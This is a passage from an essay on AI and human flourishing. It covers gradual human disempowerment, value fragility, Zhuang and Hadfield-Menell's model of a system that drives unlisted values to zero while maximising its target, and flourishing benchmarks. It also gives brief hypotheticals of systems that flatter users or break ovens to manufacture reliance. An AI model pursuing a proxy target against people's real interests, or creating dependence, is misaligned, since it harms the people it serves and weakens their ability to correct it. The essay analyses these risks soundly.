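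Even if scientists study as many topics as ever, they might all make the same mistakes. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) models this by assuming that AI increases the number of studies but also makes their errors more alike. A standard formula shows why that matters. If $n$ studies each have an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average is

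$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If $\sigma^2 = 1$, the variance is 0.1 with ten independent studies ($\rho = 0$) and about 0.23 with thirty studies and $\rho = 0.2$. These numbers are invented, but they show how scientists could publish three times as much and end up with a less reliable answer. In the model, the best result comes from a mixture of human and AI work, so even someone who sees no value in variety for its own sake has a reason to protect it.

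### The influence that comes from being needed

Being needed might make a life better, as discussed earlier. It also gives people power. Hospital managers listen to nurses who threaten to strike because a hospital can't run without nurses.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that people have much of their control over their societies because they are needed, and that they could lose it without any machine trying to seize power.

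1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a way of life that made people unable to work would not last long.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost all these roles.
3. Firms and governments that keep relying on people lose ground to those that don't.
4. Institutions then have less reason to serve people, and people lose the influence they had because they were needed.
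5. A loss in one area makes losses elsewhere harder to resist. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profits on changing laws and public opinion.

They think the loss could be permanent and even lead to extinction, since keeping people alive and well takes resources that institutions might put to other uses. As with the magazine, each decision may make sense to the person who makes it. For example, a minister who takes an AI system's advice may govern better in the short term.

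States that depend on oil revenue offer a partial comparison. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments in countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman neglect their citizens because their income comes from oil rather than people's work. It claims that most of these citizens live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where rulers spend a good deal of the oil money on public services. But Saudis can't vote their rulers out. Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one. This supports the paper's advice to tax AI use before governments stop depending on their citizens.

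In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that people would stop earning wages but doubts that they would lose control of the economy, because they own the land, companies and shares. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners, and if they do earn something, governments can tax it. He argues that people would also keep their influence over culture because they would be paying for it. The heads of the leading states and AI companies, advised by truthful AI systems, would foresee any loss of control and have strong reason to cooperate to prevent it. If AI systems do what they are meant to, Davidson thinks power is much more likely to end up with a few people than with none.

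That would not comfort the many people who own very little. Defenders of the original argument also reply that ownership depends on a state that enforces it. Someone who loses her savings can go back to work today, but not in an economy where nobody needs her work. People can also keep formal power without real control. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has no say in what it collects. Critics answer that English kings lost much of their power through war and revolution. What people will pay for in culture depends partly on what they grew up watching and reading, so their spending is a weak check on culture if machines produce nearly all of it.

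Voting may be the best safeguard. Retired people do no paid work, yet democratic governments take care not to offend them, so a group can keep its influence after it stops being economically useful. But retired people live among workers who love some of them and expect to retire themselves, so we can't assume the same would hold if nobody worked. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a special kind of company for AI agents, also relies on redistribution and politics to deal with disempowerment. It argues that the profits from automation have to go somewhere in any case. But these remedies require governments that still answer to voters, and it is disputed whether governments would.

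Davidson also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that handing decisions to well-designed AI could be an improvement, since people are often selfish and incompetent. The extra time helps only if people use it while others still need them, which they might. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that gradual scenarios assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. People who are losing their livelihoods can strike, riot and vote, and any of these might interrupt that progress.

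Davidson seems more convincing about people at the top, and Kulveit and colleagues about everyone else. Both are forecasting, and nobody has measured this kind of loss the way Doshi and Hauser measured the similarity of stories.

### Losses that a sum would miss or register late

The formula for flourishing adds up individual capacities, so it rises when ten writers improve and doesn't fall when their magazine becomes monotonous. A sum of everyone's well-being would at least include the readers' boredom, but it would mostly leave out the loss of stories that were never written, because hardly anyone misses them. Shared errors in science would show up late, perhaps when a treatment that thirty studies had supported turned out not to help patients.

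People could lose their political influence without either sum changing for a long time. A woman whose government no longer needs her can still reason, argue and mark a ballot paper, so her capacities are intact. In Sen's terms she has lost a capability, because her vote no longer changes anything. Her well-being may not fall either, as long as the people or machines in charge keep treating her well. If there is a 2% chance each year that they stop, the chance that they stop within thirty years is about 45%. The danger would not show up in a survey of well-being until they did, and by then she and her neighbours might have nothing left to bargain with.

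A defender of sums can reply that she also counts future well-being, weighted by how likely it is, so her sum already includes the danger. This is a good reply about well-being if someone can estimate the 2%, but it doesn't help the sum of capacities, which is just as high whether or not the rulers might turn on people. The reply also treats influence only as protection against future harm. Hooker lists autonomy among the elements of well-being, and someone who thinks autonomy includes a say in how one is governed would find a loss in the first year, even if the woman's rulers stayed kind forever.

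The residents of the imagined town are in a stronger position than she is because they have kept their skills and could grow their own food if the machines stopped doing it. They would still need land, though, and a list of their capacities doesn't show who owns it.

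## Whether AI systems can be given the right account of flourishing

The machines that run the imagined town need land, and somebody also has to tell them what to aim for. That instruction may leave out part of what makes life there good, and there are reasons to think the machines would destroy whatever it omits rather than merely neglect it.

### What happens to a value that nobody mentions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, gives one such reason in *Value is Fragile*. He imagines a mind with almost every human value except boredom, the wish not to do the same thing repeatedly. If it controlled the future, it might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind values the feeling of helping a friend but doesn't care whether the friend exists, so it becomes its own experience machine. A third makes real discoveries but doesn't value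 conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure this last case is possible. He thinks several of the possible omissions, though not all, would be fatal, and that a future without a detailed inheritance of human values "will contain almost nothing of worth".

Early readers objected in the comments collected as *What is human morals and metamorals?*. One pointed out that Deep Blue judged chess positions by a formula with 8,000 parts, and that anyone who lost the formula could rebuild it from the aim of winning at chess. Perhaps human values are also details that serve some simpler goal. Another commenter replied that people care about the details themselves. That seems right, since a mother who learned that her love for her children evolved because it spread her genes would not accept a more efficient way of spreading them in its place.

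A different commenter made the better objection that one goal could take over the future only if a single agent gained and kept an overwhelming lead over all others. If that is right, the worst outcomes are less likely, but competition can also push out whatever doesn't help the competitors, as in the argument about gradual disempowerment.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned the worry into a mathematical model. A person cares about several attributes of the world but can tell a robot about only some of them. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources. In their example, the designers of a website that recommends posts care about advertising revenue ($A$), the quality of people's engagement ($B$), the diversity of the content ($C$) and the well-being of the community ($D$). The true value of the site is

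$$U = A + B + C + D$$

and users' limited attention imposes the constraint

$$A^2 + B^2 + C^2 + D^2 \le 100$$

Suppose the site starts with plenty of diversity and community well-being but little revenue, and no attribute can fall below zero. The designers tell the system to maximise $A + B$ because the other two attributes are harder to measure.

| | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | $D$ | Target ($A + B$) | True value |
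|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The site improves at first, but then the target keeps rising while the true value falls. The system stops only when diversity and community well-being reach zero, because any attention still going to them could raise revenue or engagement instead. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if the system settles at a final state, every attribute omitted from its target ends up at its lowest possible level.

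True value in this example is a plain sum, yet a machine given that sum with a term missing can still drive the missing term to zero. The problem therefore remains for someone who rejects organic unities and believes that flourishing is perfectly additive.

The harm depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. If a law kept $C$ and $D$ from dropping below 4, the system would end with $A$ and $B$ at about 5.8 and a true value of about 19.7, which is higher than at the start. Nussbaum's minimum levels could protect people in a similar way, at least for the capabilities on her list. Without such floors the loss can be unlimited, but to show this Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need a further condition, roughly that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can produce this condition, because swapping one good for another eventually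 loses more value than it gains.

The model also assumes that the robot pursues its target as far as it can, that nobody changes the target, and that the attributes compete. Many goods support one another, as when friendship improves health, though a system that pursued its target hard enough would presumably reach a point where they competed. A real company also faces regulators, rivals and users who leave, so we can't tell from the model how far any actual system would go.

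Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the target is a real gain. But the designers would then have to protect things they hadn't managed to list. The other is to keep revising the target. This helps only if the robot never wastes resources, since otherwise it could do great damage before the first revision. With such a robot, people can target whichever attributes currently add the most value per unit of resources. On the website, raising $A$ from 1 to 2 uses 3 of the 100 units, while raising $C$ from 7 to 8 would use 15, so $A + B$ was a sensible first target. The designers should stop once all four attributes reach 5.

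In the model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. But the robot must not change the world faster than people can react, and people must notice what they are losing. A resident of the town whose neighbours have never relied on her might see nothing to correct.

### How far a good future could fall short

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the series *Better Futures*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) suggest that a future could lose most of its potential value even if everybody got what they wanted. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, free to live almost as they like, without war or needless suffering. They ask whether it would be at least half as good as the best future humanity could feasibly reach. By their definition, the utopia is less than half as good if a gamble with a 50% chance of that best future and a 50% chance of extinction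 would be better than having the utopia for certain.

They list many ways the utopia might fall below half, which could make the bargain less terrible than it sounds. Its people might treat digital minds badly, be far too few, or act on the wrong theory of well-being. If an objective list theory is true, filling the future with blissful machines that never learn or love anyone would waste nearly everything. If hedonism is true, varied lives full of striving might waste resources that could have supported those machines.

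One flaw can matter this much if the value of a future is a product of several factors. With scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, the average is 0.78 but the product is only 0.02. As a toy model, Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that there are $N$ factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and all independent. The expected value is then

$$E[V] = 2^{-N}$$

which for five factors is about 0.03. Three-quarters of futures score below 0.034, and even the 99.9th percentile scores only about 0.48. Because gambles fix the amounts here, one can't turn the product into a sum by taking logarithms, as with the geometric mean, without changing which gambles are worth taking.

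The low numbers depend heavily on the assumption that the five factors are independent. If they always rose and fell together, the expected value would be one-sixth, more than five times as high. The factors are probably partly correlated, since a society that reasons well about digital minds is likely to reason well about other things. The toy model illustrates how a future could fall short, but it isn't evidence that most futures would.

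In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse says that a future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible future's value needn't be bleak. Its joy, freedom and discoveries would be real, and it could be far better than anything people have known. A reader asked why anyone should aim for the best future when almost every attempt will miss, instead of steadily improving the society we have. Moorhouse answered that he hopes the two aims recommend similar actions, such as preventing a few people from seizing power. The reader pointed out that the aims sometimes conflict, because the nearest improvement can take society further from the best one.

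MacAskill has since tried to say more about what the best future would contain in *The Saturation View*, published by Forethought. He observes that standard theories recommend finding the single best kind of life and copying it as often as possible. On his view, lives of the same kind add less and less value as their number grows, so a varied future is better than endless repetition of one blissful experience.

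The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that "no one benefits from this variety". According to *The reified referent*, MacAskill replied that he wasn't claiming each person would be better off. His view therefore needs something like the extra term $G$ from the example of the two societies, and value individualists will reject it for the same reason.

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* defends variety in a way that individualists could accept. Following John Stuart Mill, it argues that variety is valuable because people learn which lives are worth living by trying different ones. It also argues that no theorist can work out the best future in advance, because the people whose experience would be the evidence haven't lived yet. This is a good reason not to give a powerful AI system a finished formula for flourishing, though its designers still have to give it some guidance.

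### Whether the target can include a shared good

Developers most often try to align AI systems with people's preferences. Companies train chatbots partly by asking people which of two answers is better and rewarding the system for producing answers like the preferred one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that even this training doesn't really target preferences, because someone who marks an answer as less harmful is applying a standard of harmlessness, not reporting what she wants for herself.

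They also warn against adding up such answers. If most people say they would enjoy an AI that produced copyrighted stories, their answers are evidence about enjoyment, not about whether the AI should copy authors' work. If most people fail to notice that an image demeans women, a system trained on the majority's judgment won't treat it as demeaning either. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't help here, because it concerns how well off people are and these answers measure something else. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that the training data record what people thought when they answered and don't change when their views do.

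Preferences can in principle represent a shared good, such as the survival of a village choir, because people can have preferences about anything. But a system that learns preferences from behaviour may still miss that good. Suppose each of twenty singers would rather stay at home on a wet Tuesday, as long as enough of the others turn up. An AI system detects their reluctance to go out and recommends something good to watch to each of them. They enjoy their evenings at home, but the choir has disbanded by spring, although all twenty wanted it to continue.

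Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead meet the standards of its social role, which the people it affects would negotiate. An assistant's role would include respecting its user's values and other people's. This could help the choir, because a good personal assistant might remind singers to come, as a good choir secretary does. But the singers would have to agree on that standard before the choir folds.

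*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes aligning institutions along with AI systems. It describes how a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes "daily active users" for a platform and then revenue for its shareholders, with information about what the user cared about lost at each step. It argues that writing values down in ordinary language doesn't solve this. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to "be helpful" could justify supplying them, refusing, or explaining the ideas.

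They propose "thick models of value", which record why something matters and how it relates to other values and to social practices. One existing method is to interview people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. People describe what they would pay attention to when choosing their words, and slogans like "pro-life" and "pro-choice" are set aside. An answer counts as a value only if the person doesn't treat it merely as a means to something else.

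This approach is the most promising of the three for shared goods. It can record that bowing expresses respect only where people share the practice, which is close to Taylor's point about waving. It also lets a singer explain that she stays home because she is tired but would be very sorry to lose the choir. But the interviewer hears from one person at a time, and the answers might not reveal that the choir's survival depends on whether the others come. Edelman and colleagues admit that thick models remain mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

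In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI systems to support flourishing as well as avoid harm. They compare AI safety to twentieth-century psychology, which studied mental illness for decades before it paid much attention to living well. A chatbot can refuse every dangerous request and still flatter its users. To avoid paternalism, Laukkonen and colleagues want users to decide what flourishing means. One user might choose a system that simply follows instructions, while another might ask for one that holds her to her long-term goals.

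This respects individuals but doesn't protect shared goods. All ten magazine writers could choose the AI system that made their own stories best, and Celeste has already chosen Max. Laukkonen and colleagues would also give communities a say, which might protect the magazine if its writers agreed to limit their use of AI. But people within a community disagree. If twelve singers want to keep the choir going and eight would rather have their Tuesdays free, letting the community decide still leaves its members to settle the disagreement.

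### What flourishing scores measure

A company that adopted one of these targets would also want to know whether its system was meeting it. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which tests language models with 1,229 questions across seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Some questions have correct answers. For the rest, other AI models, instructed to act as experts on each dimension, judge the answers. They may judge an answer on several dimensions, so advice about money can lose marks for what it implies about character.

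The benchmark combines the seven scores with a geometric mean. In the first results, which BigDATAwire published in July 2025, the average scores were 81 for finances, 72 for health, 67 for relationships, 65 for happiness, 58 for character, 56 for meaning and 35 for faith. The ordinary average of these is 62 and their geometric mean is about 60, so even with a very poor score for faith, using the geometric mean lowers the result by only about two points. OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall score, 72, and no model reached the threshold of 90. Gloo, the technology company that runs the benchmark, later reported in *Flourishing AI Initiative* (2025) that the initial scores had ranged up to the high 80s. That is hard to reconcile with a top score of 72, unless the later figure refers to something other than overall scores.

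Gloo also runs a version that judges answers from a Christian worldview. In June 2026, Gloo tested 36 models on it, and none scored above 78. The models averaged 50 for faith, 59 for meaning and 61 for character. Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026) says that models score lower on this version than on the general one. A Christian user may well find the lower scores informative, but the models' usual fault was to give neutral, secular answers, which many other users would count as a strength. No single score can measure how well a model supports flourishing for both groups, because they disagree about what flourishing is.

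Both versions also grade only what models write, not its effects on the people who read it. A chatbot could score 100 for its advice to Ann about keeping up her friendship with Bob, even if she talked to it every evening instead of seeing him.

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose measuring AI systems' effects on people across physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. They would combine surveys with records of people's behaviour and living conditions. They also propose a "Return on Flourishing", modelled on return on investment. It would compare how much better people fare with an AI system than they would without it against the system's costs and risks, and against other ways the money could have been spent.

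Ruan and colleagues add safeguards so that gains in one area can't hide serious losses in another. Suppose a company's new system raises its workers' financial score by 5 and lowers their relational score by 3. Adding the two changes gives a gain of 2, but with a safeguard the system could be rejected for the relational loss. The safeguard blocks the trade-off that the two-step formula allows. But Ruan and colleagues haven't tested their framework in the field or settled how much each area should count, and they say it isn't ready to serve as an AI system's goal.

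Relationships are especially hard to measure, as the chatbot trials showed. A loneliness index measures whether a person feels she has the company she wants, and a belonging index measures whether she feels accepted, but both give one score per person. A village of 100 people has 100 loneliness scores but 4,950 possible pairs of neighbours. Two villages could have the same scores even if people in one confide in each other and people in the other confide in chatbots.

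Ruan and colleagues describe some of what the scores leave out. Friends tell each other their fears, build up a shared past and make sacrifices, as when Alice drives Bill to the airport even though she hates driving. Ruan and colleagues also discuss a trial in which Ibrahim and colleagues had people use more or less flattering chatbots for three weeks. Those who used the more flattering ones became less satisfied with meeting people in person and were more likely to go back to the chatbot, changes that a loneliness score could miss.

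Researchers could learn more by asking what friends do for each other, but the answers would make a risky goal for a powerful AI system. A system told to maximise how much the town's residents rely on one another could succeed by breaking their ovens, so that everybody needed the baker again. If being needed is good, it is good as a response to needs that people really have, so a system that created needs would not be serving its purpose.

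### Who chooses the target

Even a perfect account of flourishing might leave something out if nobody had any part in choosing it. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, holds that we should care about how decisions are made as well as what they achieve. Hardly anyone minds when a machine diagnoses cancer more accurately than a doctor, but a prisoner might reasonably mind being sentenced by a machine, even if its sentence was less biased than a human judge's. Part of the point of a trial is that the defendant answers to fellow citizens who can themselves be held to account.

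Tasioulas also thinks that taking part is central to well-being. If a government put a happiness drug in the water supply, people would feel better without doing anything, but he denies that they would be living well. In politics, taking part affirms that citizens are free and equal. In paragraph 107 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV similarly objects to a morality for AI that a few people set for everybody else.

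The designers of the town's machines could try to meet this objection by adding participation to the list of things to promote. But suppose the machines predicted perfectly how the residents would vote after a long debate, then carried out the result without holding the debate or the vote. The residents would get the policies they would have chosen without having chosen any of them. This would be Nozick's result machine applied to politics. To avoid it, the machines would have to leave some decisions to the residents, including ones the machines could make better.

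Another reason Tasioulas gives for leaving decisions to people is that values are often incommensurable, so several options may be reasonable and none of them best. A woman deciding between teaching and surgery may have no correct answer to find, and she partly forms her character by choosing. If he is right, Moorhouse and MacAskill's assumption that any two futures can be compared is doubtful.

But AI systems have to respond to users even though people disagree about what flourishing is. If a user asks whether to move closer to her ageing mother or take a job abroad, a chatbot has to advise her, question her or decline to answer. Each response reflects some view about what is good for her or about whose decision it is. The neutral answers that Gloo marked down are also a default. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest letting users choose their own settings, but somebody must still choose a default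 for those who never do. Tasioulas himself accepts that disagreement doesn't excuse anyone from taking a stand on what is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill make a related point about the long-term future, where there is often "no safe option" that most reasonable moral views would approve.

Some defaults are still better than others. MacAskill hopes society will first reach "viatopia", a condition in which the risk of catastrophe is low, many moral views can flourish, people make major decisions thoughtfully, and many futures remain open. A chatbot could apply the same idea on a small scale by helping the woman see what each choice involves and leaving the decision to her. This default isn't neutral either, since someone who believes that children must care for their parents will think it gives her too much freedom. But she can easily overrule it, so a mistake would do less harm than if the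 chatbot had steered her without telling her.

A formal right to change a default isn't always enough. The remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model works only while people can see what is going wrong and have the power to correct it. Suppose the town's residents had debated for a year and then voted unanimously to let the machines do everything. No small group would have imposed the decision, but the residents might still have been mistaken about what they were giving up. Their grandchildren, who never voted, could hold another vote, but they would be deciding whether to return to a way of life that none of them had known.
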